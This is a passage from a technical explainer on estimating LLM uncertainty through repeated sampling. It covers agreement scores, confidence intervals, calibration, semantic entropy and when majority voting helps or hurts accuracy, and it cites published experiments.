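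Each sample needs a new conversation because earlier answers become part of the context. A second answer in the same conversation therefore comes from a different distribution and may simply repeat the first. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* used a separate request for each sample because several completions from one request might be more alike. In principle, completions from one request are just as independent if the software uses fresh random numbers for each. A fixed seed is a more serious problem, since ten requests with the same seed can return ten copies of one sample, which looks like perfect agreement.

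With multiple-choice questions, it can be reasonable to change only the order of the options between samples, because models can favour an option for its position. Testoni and Calixto (2025) did this in *Mind the Gap*, shuffling the options before every sample when they tested ten open-weight models on 1,810 clinical questions. Agreement then reflects both the random draws and the order of the options.

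### Why a list of answers is not a set of samples

Asking for ten answers in a single reply takes less computation than drawing ten independent samples, but it doesn't measure how often the model would give each answer. The model computes each item from a context that already contains the earlier ones, and lists rarely contain repeats. An answer with a probability of 90% and one with a probability of 1% therefore each appear once. In ten independent samples, the 90% answer would appear about nine times.

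In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) ask a model to rate its confidence in several rival answers. They need many different candidates, but independent samples mostly repeat the most likely ones, so they use beam search where they can and otherwise ask the model for a list. Neither approach works for measuring agreement, which depends on how often independent samples repeat an answer.

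### Refusals and unreadable replies

Leaving "I'm not sure" out of the bridge example would raise the agreement from 7/10 to 7/9, or 78%. It is safer to keep every sample in the total, group refusals separately and report their number. The refusal group must not count as an answer, because otherwise ten refusals out of ten would score as perfect agreement.

When Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, they set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". This keeps repeated refusals from counting as certainty, but the word search is crude, since "the artist is unknown" can be a correct answer.

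Badly formatted replies are easier to recover. Testoni and Calixto asked for the letter of the chosen option in square brackets, and 5% to 6% of replies didn't follow this format. They used a small Llama model to match those replies to an option, and it was right in 92 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. At that rate, it would mismatch only about 0.4% of all replies.

Replies that hit the length limit are a bigger problem. A model is more likely to reach it on a hard question, and the unfinished replies may be the ones that would have disagreed. Discarding them can therefore make the measured agreement too high. It is better to raise the limit and draw all the samples again, or to count unfinished replies as giving no answer.

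### How the decoding rule changes agreement

Suppose the answer is a single token and the model gives three candidates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The table shows how often each would appear in a very large number of samples.

| Decoding rule | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
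| Temperature 0.25 | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model itself is the same in the first and last rows. It can show 94% agreement on a question at temperature 0.25 and 60% on the same question at temperature 1, so agreement scores from different settings are not comparable.

Agreement at one temperature can't be simply converted to agreement at another, because changing the temperature can also change which of two questions looks more certain. Suppose question 1 has one answer with a probability of 50% and five others with 10% each, while question 2 has two answers with 55% and 45%. At temperature 1, question 2 has the higher agreement, 55% against 50%. At temperature 0.5, question 1 has the higher agreement, 83% against 60%. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which reduces the combined share of the five less likely answers to question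 1 from 50% to 17%, but reduces the share of the second answer to question 2 only from 45% to 40%.

When answers are longer than one token, the most common sampled answer may differ from the greedy one. In the three-route example, the greedy answer was 12, but only 32.5% of samples at temperature 1 matched it, and the other 67.5% gave 15. A user who samples to check a greedy answer should count the samples that match it, because the most common answer may be one the user never saw.

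### What ten samples can tell

Agreement in a small set of samples is only a rough estimate of an answer's probability. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of probabilities that are reasonably compatible with the count. If a share s of n samples gave the answer, the interval is

( s + z²/2n ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

For unanimous answers, the Wilson intervals are more realistic than the more familiar interval of about two standard errors each way. With 10 matches out of 10, the familiar interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies that ten samples leave no uncertainty.

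| Samples | Interval if 80% match | Interval if all match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38–96% | 57–100% |
| 10 | 49–94% | 72–100% |
| 20 | 58–92% | 84–100% |
| 100 | 71–87% | 96–100% |

If eight of ten sampled answers match, the model might give that answer 50% of the time or 90% of the time. Ten matches are also limited evidence that the model always gives the same answer, because an answer with a probability of 80% appears in all ten samples about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

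The formula assumes that the samples are independent and that the answer was chosen before counting. Agreement is instead calculated for whichever answer turns out to be most common, which inflates it when there are few samples. With the 60%, 30% and 10% answers above, agreement among ten samples averages about 62%. It also averages 62% when two answers have a probability of 50% each, because one of them leads by chance about three-quarters of the time. Ten samples can therefore distinguish a near-certain answer from an even split, but they can't reliably identify a modest favourite.

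These intervals bound how often the model would give the answer at the same settings, not the chance that the answer is right. A model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it in every sample, and the interval of 72% to 100% then describes how often it would make that mistake.

Low agreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong either. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Name a city in the UK". This request has many correct answers, so some variation would remain however much data a model had learned from. Agreement is easiest to interpret when the question has one right answer and the prompt makes clear how precise that answer should be.

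### Calibration and AUROC

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Checking this requires questions with known answers. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. For example, if 60 answers have an agreement score of 0.9 and 48 of them (80%) are right, while 40 have a score of 0.5 and 22 of them (55%) are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

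AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three right answers score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.4, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

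A score can be well calibrated and have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and every answer gets a score of 0.7, the calibration is perfect, but the AUROC is 0.5 because the scores don't differ between correct and wrong answers. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can make the calibration much worse.

Testoni and Calixto's clinical results show the same split. They sampled ten answers to each question and scored it by how widely the answers spread over the four options. The results for these four models come from their run at temperature 1.

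| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.4% | 0.873 | 0.040 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60.2% | 0.708 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.2% | 0.868 | 0.101 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 76.7% | 0.898 | 0.119 |

Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral are equally well calibrated, but the scores separate right from wrong answers much better for Llama. DeepSeek-R1-70B has the best separation of all ten models, as measured by AUROC, but the worst calibration. AUROC matters more for choosing the least certain tenth of answers to send to a doctor, while calibration matters more for reading a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

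### Semantic entropy for free text

Step 4 of the procedure is easy when the answers are numbers or option letters, but sentences require a test of whether two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use mutual entailment, which groups two answers together if each one, read with the question, logically implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test when the question asks for the capital of France.

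A program can do the grouping in one pass. It puts the first answer in its own group, then compares each later answer with one member of every existing group. If the two imply each other, the answer joins that group. An answer that fits no group starts a new one. For this comparison, Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained to recognise entailment. On 300 answers they labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 instead.

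Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

SE = − Σ P(c) × ln P(c), for all groups c

P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with three answers to the question about France: "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. As three separate answers, they have an entropy of 0.94. Combining the first two gives groups of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. Raising e to the entropy gives the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy, about 2.6 before grouping and 1.4 after.

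Entropy uses more of the distribution than agreement does. If six of ten samples give one answer and four give another, the agreement is 60% and the entropy is 0.67. If the other four all differ from each other, the agreement stays at 60% but the entropy rises to 1.23. Neither measure is better in general, since having one common alternative is different from having several rare ones. The entropy of ten samples can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30, however many answers the model might give.

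The probability of each group, P(c), can be calculated from the model's token probabilities or by counting samples. Counting sets P(c) to the share of samples in group c, so it works with any service that returns text. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. Counting also avoids a complication described in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025). Modern software can return token probabilities computed before temperature is applied, so using these probabilities to weight samples drawn at temperature 0.5 mixes two distributions.

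Entropy predicts errors better when answers are grouped by meaning. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Counting the distinct meanings works nearly as well as semantic entropy on some tasks. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests with ten samples per question, counting scored 0.79 and semantic entropy 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The gap was wider on CoQA, which asks about a given passage, where counting scored 0.66 and semantic entropy 0.77.

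The test for equal meaning can also be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but not the other way around, so the program put them in different groups and flagged a consistent answer as unreliable. Asking for "the year" in the prompt would have prevented this.

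### Checking the claims in a long answer

Two biographies of the same person almost never mean exactly the same, even if every fact in both is right. One may begin with family and the other with career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore test each claim separately:

1. A model splits the text into factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
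3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. The program computes the semantic entropy of those three answers plus the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

Suppose the claim is that a painter was born in Leeds, and the three answers to one question are Leeds, Leeds and York. Counting the claim as a fourth answer, 3/4 are Leeds and 1/4 are York, which gives an entropy of 0.56. If a second question gives the same split and the answers to the other four questions all agree with the claim, the claim's score is the average entropy over the six questions, 0.19.

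The researchers tried this on 21 biographies written by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Each biography required about 130 short answers, plus the calls that wrote the questions. Most of the method's errors came from questions that missed the point of the claim. For short answers, the researchers also relaxed the grouping rule so that two answers matched if one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. For example, 1998 and 1 October 1998 would count as the same answer.

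SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is an earlier and simpler method. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages at temperature 0, then 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. For every sentence in the original passage, a language model judged whether each of the 20 versions supported it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. A higher score means the sentence is more suspect. For example, a sentence with 14 yeses, 5 noes and 1 unclear verdict scores 5.5/20, or 0.275.

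Human reviewers rated 27% of the 1,908 sentences in the passages accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely made up. Manakul and colleagues also tried four other ways to compare a sentence with the samples, including a classifier that detects contradictions and a simple model of word frequencies. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later system, includes the same kind of frequency model but also pools words with similar meanings.

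When a version leaves out a true but minor detail, SelfCheckGPT may return a "no" verdict because the version doesn't support the detail, even though nothing contradicts it. The claim-by-claim method avoids this by asking a direct question about each fact, which is the main reason to accept its extra steps. SelfCheckGPT is easier to set up, but it still takes a lot of computation. A typical passage has eight sentences, so it needs 20 complete rewrites and 160 verdicts.

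### Which temperature to sample at

Sampling at a low temperature hides disagreement between answers, while a high temperature adds answers the model would rarely give otherwise. Kuhn and colleagues found the best AUROC on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5, which they explained as a balance between varied and accurate samples. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 with top-k sampling (k = 50) and nucleus sampling (p = 0.9), and did not find their method particularly sensitive to these settings. They judged correctness on a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1.

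Other results also favour moderate or high temperatures. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) warns that sampling-based methods should not be expected to work at very low temperatures, and that even lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes uncertainty harder to estimate. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026), which tested models that also accept images or sound, most of the established methods compared did best at a temperature of around 1.

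Differences between temperatures are often small or erratic. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sampled answers after each step of a model's reasoning and tracked their spread. Cases where the spread changed steadily in one direction were more accurate than the rest by 23 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1. The paper argues that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add noise. This is plausible, but these four figures don't show it.

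Testoni and Calixto normally sampled at temperature 0.6 with p = 0.9, and repeated their clinical tests at temperature 1. The change had little effect on the ranking of the models by accuracy or on the quality of the uncertainty scores, but both accuracy and calibration got worse for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model. The other reasoning model among the ten models tested showed no such decline, so the result doesn't prove that reasoning models are more sensitive to the change. Still, a setting that is harmless for most models needs checking on the one in use.

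*SIMBA UQ* (2025) draws samples at several temperatures instead of choosing one, and suggests using the high-temperature samples only to judge the low-temperature ones. The score may rank answers well, but it doesn't estimate the probability of an answer under any single decoding rule, so Wilson intervals don't apply to it.

Temperature 1 without a cutoff is the natural choice for estimating the model's own answer distribution. For ranking answers, any temperature from 0.5 to 1 is defensible. Keeping the temperature fixed matters more than its exact value, because a threshold such as "accept at 80% agreement" means something different at each temperature.

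### Uncertainty scores from a single reply

Token probabilities provide an uncertainty score without repeated samples, and the decoding rule affects that score too. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) compared nine deterministic decoding rules, including greedy decoding and beam search. They scored each text by its total probability and by the average entropy of its token distributions, and measured how well each score identified poor outputs in trivia, summaries, translation and programming. On their scale, 100 means the score picks out the worst outputs perfectly, and a negative value means it tends to rank good outputs as more uncertain than bad ones.

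Contrastive search had the best average results on models trained on human preferences. It chooses from the most probable tokens but penalises any that closely resemble the text so far, which reduces repetition. The researchers suggest this helps because repetition makes a model overconfident. But the gain is small. On two of the models, Llama3-8B-RLHF and Zephyr-7B, contrastive search beat greedy decoding by 0.4 to 1.3 points, with average scores between 22 and 31. Beam search did worse than greedy decoding on both.

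The kind of task mattered far more. For Zephyr with greedy decoding, the score based on total probability was 65 on trivia but −27 on programming. A user who rejected the least probable programs would therefore have thrown away too many good ones.

In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Hashimoto and colleagues also tried temperature and nucleus sampling. The total-probability score averaged 31.2 with greedy decoding, 30.8 with temperature sampling and 31.0 with nucleus sampling. This is consistent with the large effect of temperature on agreement, because agreement counts the answers that the random draws produce, whereas these scores use the probabilities behind one text. The model computes those probabilities even when greedy decoding uses only the highest.

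## When voting over repeated answers helps and when it hurts

Majority voting samples several answers and returns the most common one. This raises accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is right and lowers it where that answer is wrong. Most tests contain both kinds of question, so the overall effect depends on the mix. Voting added 18 points for some models in 2022, but large models now usually gain a point or two at most.

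### The original method and its gains

Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 as self-consistency. Their prompts contained worked examples, so the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers drew 40 samples per question and chose the most common answer, even if it fell short of a majority. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with voting. A version of GPT-3 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%.

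Much of the benefit came from sampling different lines of reasoning. Wang and colleagues also voted over greedy answers to 40 versions of the prompt, each with its examples in a different order. With LaMDA-137B, another Google model, this scored 19.2%, compared with 17.1% for one greedy answer and 27.7% for a vote over 40 sampled answers. These older gains are no guide to how much voting helps current models, which get far more questions right with a single answer.

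### Voting between two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample has an independent probability q of being right. A vote among five samples is right if at least three of them are:

P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

If each of five answers independently has a 0.6 chance of being correct, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five are correct are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078. The majority is therefore correct 68% of the time. If each answer has a 0.4 chance, the majority is correct 32% of the time. Adding more votes widens the gap between these two results.

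| Votes | Each sample right 60% of the time | Each sample right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

If a coin toss settles ties, an even number of votes is no better than one fewer, so four votes are no better than three.

A model's average accuracy isn't enough to tell whether voting will help (Liu, 2026, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*). Take three models that all average 60%. The first has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, and a majority vote over five answers raises its accuracy to 68%. The second is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so voting leaves it at 60%. The third has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Voting over five answers raises its accuracy on the first half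 to 99% but lowers it on the second half to 16%, so its average falls to 58%.

Liu shows that two samples per question can help tell such models apart, given a set of questions with known answers. Voting over three answers is certain to beat using a single answer if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. The first model passes this test, with shares of 48% and 16%, while the third fails it, with 30% and 25%. Failing doesn't prove that voting will hurt, and the shares are only estimates when the set of questions is small.

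### Voting among many answers

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win the vote even if its probability is far below 50%. Suppose it is 35%. In the first case below, 13 wrong answers have 5% each. In the second, one wrong answer has 45% and four others have 5% each. The table shows how often the vote returns the right answer, with ties settled at random.

| Samples | Errors scattered | One wrong answer at 45% |
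|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 57% | 38% |
| 40 | over 99% | 24% |
| 400 | almost 100% | 1% |

Voting over five samples helps slightly even in the second case, because it filters out the four rare answers. With more samples, the more common wrong answer wins more often. Someone who saw a small gain from five samples and moved up to 40 would make the result worse.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the vote converges on the model's most common answer, so accuracy on a test levels off at the share of questions where that answer is right. They also analysed 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, and voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. Only 20% of the problems had right answers in more than half of their samples. So on more than half of the problems that voting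 got right, the right answer won without a majority because the errors were scattered across different wrong answers.

Voting over repeated samples from one model fails when the model gives a wrong answer a high probability every time. Researchers often blame correlated samples, but this is misleading because the samples behave like independent draws. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions and found that a problem's success rate varied between them by little more than expected from sampling noise.

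Subject and format affect how often one wrong answer dominates. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a study of voting across different models, found that separately trained models almost never shared wrong answers on competition mathematics, but sometimes did on graduate-level science. One shared mistake was to report a quantity in the usual textbook unit. Multiple choice also makes errors coincide, because there are few wrong options.

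### Worse on most questions, better on average

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models answered each question 64 times at temperature 0.7. For every question, Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote among 64.

| Model | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | Average, one sample | Average, 64 votes |
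|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Both results can hold because the gains were larger than the losses. Suppose that on six questions out of ten, the right answer has a probability of 20% and loses the vote to a more common wrong answer. On the other four, the right answer has a probability of 60% and wins. Voting then lowers accuracy by 20 points on the six questions and raises it by 40 points on the other four, so average accuracy rises from 36% to 40%.

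Voting can lower accuracy on a question by at most 50 points, because a right answer that isn't the most common has a probability below 50%. With four options, voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points, because a right answer can be the most common with a probability just over 25%. Bahuguna's data fit these limits. The largest losses for the two models were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

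For someone who asks many equally important questions, the average matters more than the number of drops, which includes even tiny ones. But the average gain isn't dependable either. On the 151 questions Bahuguna had set aside to confirm the pattern, Qwen scored 31.8% with or without voting. Qwen is better evidence than Llama, whose single-sample score of 27.3% is barely above the 25% that guessing would give.

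If a program could tell in advance which questions voting would make it get wrong, it could use a single sample for those. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of votes for each question would put Qwen 10 to 12 points above its single-sample score. He tried to get some of this gain with a rule based on agreement. The program drew eight samples and returned the most common answer if at least six of them gave it. Otherwise, it voted among 64. The rule used about a third fewer samples than always voting among 64, but scored about a tenth of a point lower, at 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama. None of the 22 settings he tried did meaningfully better.

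Bahuguna doesn't explain the failure, but the rule's design probably accounts for much of it. If six of eight samples agree, the rule skips the 64-sample vote, which saves computation and usually leaves the answer unchanged. Otherwise, it holds the vote. To raise accuracy, the rule would have to detect questions whose most common answer is wrong, and samples can agree strongly on those too.

### Votes that overturn a right greedy answer

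Bahuguna compares voting with a random sample. People who normally use greedy decoding need to know how often a vote would replace a right greedy answer with a wrong one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, measured this on two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used 200 questions from each of two mathematics tests, five samples per question, and two versions of each model, one in 16-bit precision and one compressed to 4 bits. The change in accuracy is simple to calculate:

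change = share of questions the vote corrects − share of questions the vote spoils

Voting beat greedy decoding in seven of the eight combinations, by 1.5 to 7 points, but in all eight it changed some answers from right to wrong. With the 16-bit Qwen model on GSM8K, voting corrected 12% of answers and changed 10.5% from right to wrong, for a net gain of only 1.5 points.

Voting lowered the compressed Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 3 points, correcting 8 answers and spoiling 14. A difference that small could easily be chance. In 80% to 90% of the spoiled cases, the winning answer had only one or two of the five votes, and the right answer was often among the samples. Yang and colleagues doubt that more samples are the obvious remedy, but they tested only five. Two votes out of five are weak evidence of which answer the model gives most often, so taking more samples might have prevented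 some of these errors.

### How reasoning changes the errors

Reasoning models are right more often, but when they are wrong, they are more likely to repeat the same mistake. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* with Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning at length first. Both modes use the same parameters, so differences in training or size can't explain the result. Althoubi ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions on five tests, sampling eight answers per question.

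He measured repetition with the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), for all wrong answers a

Suppose six samples are wrong, four of them with the answer 12 and two with 20. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. It would be 0 if all six differed and 1 if all six matched. The table gives the average over all questions with at least two wrong samples.

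| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. Reasoning may remove the easy errors, which would leave the two modes wrong about different questions, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index rose in nine of the ten cases, by a median of 0.124, and the tenth had too few such questions to compare. This is good evidence that the reasoning itself concentrates the errors, at least in Qwen3.

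Voting achieved at least as large a share of the possible improvement for models with reasoning as for models without. This is surprising because the reasoning models' errors were more concentrated, which should make voting less useful. On MATH-500, eight votes added only 1.1 points with reasoning and 3.5 points without, but the reasoning models had fewer errors left to correct. When each gain is divided by the distance to 100%, the share is a quarter for both groups. On the other four tests, it was 16% with reasoning and 9% without.

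The penalty doesn't show up in these totals because reasoning also leaves fewer doubtful questions, where fewer than half of the samples are right. Across the ten comparisons, they averaged 36.9% of questions with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. Almost all of voting's problems arise on these questions. When most samples were right, the vote picked a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time.

On the doubtful questions, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for models with reasoning and 14.4% of the time for models without it. The difference is in the direction the collision index predicts, but it could be chance because the reasoning models had so few doubtful questions.

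Althoubi also attributes the failure of Bahuguna's agreement rule to concentrated errors. Bahuguna's two models have no reasoning mode, so switching on reasoning can't be the cause. But even with reasoning switched off, Qwen3's wrong answers on GPQA Diamond coincided more than 60% of the time, so concentrated errors may still be part of the explanation.

### Giving confident samples more weight

Plain voting counts every sample equally. Confidence-weighted voting gives each sample a confidence score and adds up the scores for each answer. If three samples answer 12 with a confidence of 0.6 each and two answer 15 with 0.95 each, then 12 wins the plain vote by three to two, but 15 wins the weighted vote by 1.9 to 1.8.

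Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five tests, which makes 280 comparisons with plain voting. The weights came from signals such as token probabilities, reply length and the number of hedging words. At the usual 5% significance level, about 14 comparisons should look significant by chance. Only five did, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

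Weighting picked the same answer as plain voting in 98.5% of cases, so it rarely had a chance to help. When the two differed, the weighted answer was right 56.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found something similar in 2022. Weighting PaLM's answers by length-adjusted probability gave a GSM8K score of 74.1%, against 74.4% for plain voting, because the model assigned its samples nearly equal probabilities. Without the length adjustment, the score fell to 59.9%.

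Weighting votes by confidence helps only if right answers have higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. In a further experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, Bahuguna compared the probability of the chosen option letter with that of the next best letter. Even when a sampled answer disagreed with the majority, the model typically favoured the chosen letter by odds of at least 780 million to one. Across questions, higher confidence went with slightly better accuracy, but he detected no difference in confidence between right and wrong answers to the same question.

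In Althoubi's study of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a high probability for the answer token was a sign of a right answer when reasoning was off, but a sign of a wrong answer when reasoning was on.

Weighting votes may still help in some settings. Bahuguna notes that earlier work on confidence-informed self-consistency found signals that could distinguish right samples from wrong ones within a question. Althoubi's tests also used only eight samples and didn't cover methods that discard unconfident samples. Still, plain voting is the sensible default unless tests show that weighting works better on the model and task in question.

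### Having a right answer among the samples

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right, keeps rising as k grows, even on questions where voting gets worse. Suppose each sample has a 10% chance of giving the right answer and a 50% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. A set of 50 samples will then include the right answer 99.5% of the time, but a vote over them will almost always return that wrong answer.

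Bay and Yearick measured the gap on published collections of samples.

| Model and test | Samples per question | At least one right | Vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 88% | 45% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 100% | 97% |

*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) describes this gap as the headroom that plain voting leaves. On multiple-choice questions, much of the gap can come from luck. Sixteen random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time, so a high pass@16 on such a test is almost no evidence of the model's ability.

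The gap matters most where a program can check answers, for example by running code against tests, putting a solution back into an equation, or passing a formal proof to a proof checker. With a reliable check, the right answer only has to appear once, so extra samples keep helping long after the majority answer has stopped changing.

An unreliable check limits how much repeated sampling can help. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are right, and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests anyway. The first program to pass is then right only two thirds of the time (10/15), however many programs the model writes. Better tests would raise that share.

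Asking the model to check its own samples is a poor substitute for voting. Mirzaei gave small Qwen2.5 models eight of their own samples and asked them to pick the best. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, voting over the same eight answers scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on two mathematics tests. For the 7-billion-parameter model, voting led by 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be chance. Mirzaei also compared voting with methods in which a model criticises, rewrites or debates its answers, giving each method the same number of tokens. None reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons.

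Training a separate model to check the answers may work better than voting. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to score reasoning, using official explanations of questions from the American law school admission test. On 77 new questions, choosing the highest-scoring of five samples gave the right answer 63.6% of the time, compared with 55.8% for voting. The result is promising, but the test was very small, and the checker's lead came from getting nine questions right that voting missed while missing three that voting got right.

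Methods that choose among existing samples can't succeed when none of the samples is right, and *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that this limited them. Methods that produce a new answer can overcome this limit, but they can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Results on large models

Ku also tested voting on large reasoning models, sampling five answers to each of 1,037 law school admission questions. The last two columns show how many first answers the vote changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

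| Model | First answer | Five votes | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 97.8% | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 98 | 58 |

Ku considers the large models' gains from voting too small to matter in practice. Whether they matter depends on how serious an error is, since voting cut GPT-5's mistakes from 28 to 10. A better reason to doubt the gains is that in a separate run with one answer per question, each of the four large models scored within 0.2 points of its voting result. The first answers in the voting run may therefore have been worse than usual.

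Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, reports a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MATH-500 rose from 98% to 99.6% with 15 samples, which used about 15 times as many tokens. A smaller Gemini model gained 0.4 points with 20 samples on questions that require facts from several documents. The smaller model's mathematics score fell slightly beyond 15 samples, but a second model chose the final answer in these tests, so the fall may be unrelated to voting.

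Newer models show no clear gain either. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tried three votes on questions about legal documents. On 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 82.5% to 82.9% when the researchers repeated the same request. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times to every question, so voting left its score at 83.3%. On 93 further questions, with varied requests, Claude lost 0.6 points and Gemini gained 0.4. With so few questions, the study could have missed a real gain of a point or two.

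Voting can also do worse than a single call. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4% on questions about videos, while a single ordinary call scored 78.5%. The runs often made the same mistake, such as counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots.

Voting often can't correct the errors that remain, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), four recent models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered each question eight times. Between 18% and 22% of their unanimous answers were wrong.

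## How well agreement predicts correctness

Answers that a model repeats across samples are right more often than answers that vary, but the size of the difference depends on the model and the questions. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested two recent models on financial questions and found that consistent answers were wrong 6% of the time and inconsistent ones 34%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used harder science questions, on which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed.

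### What more samples can't remove

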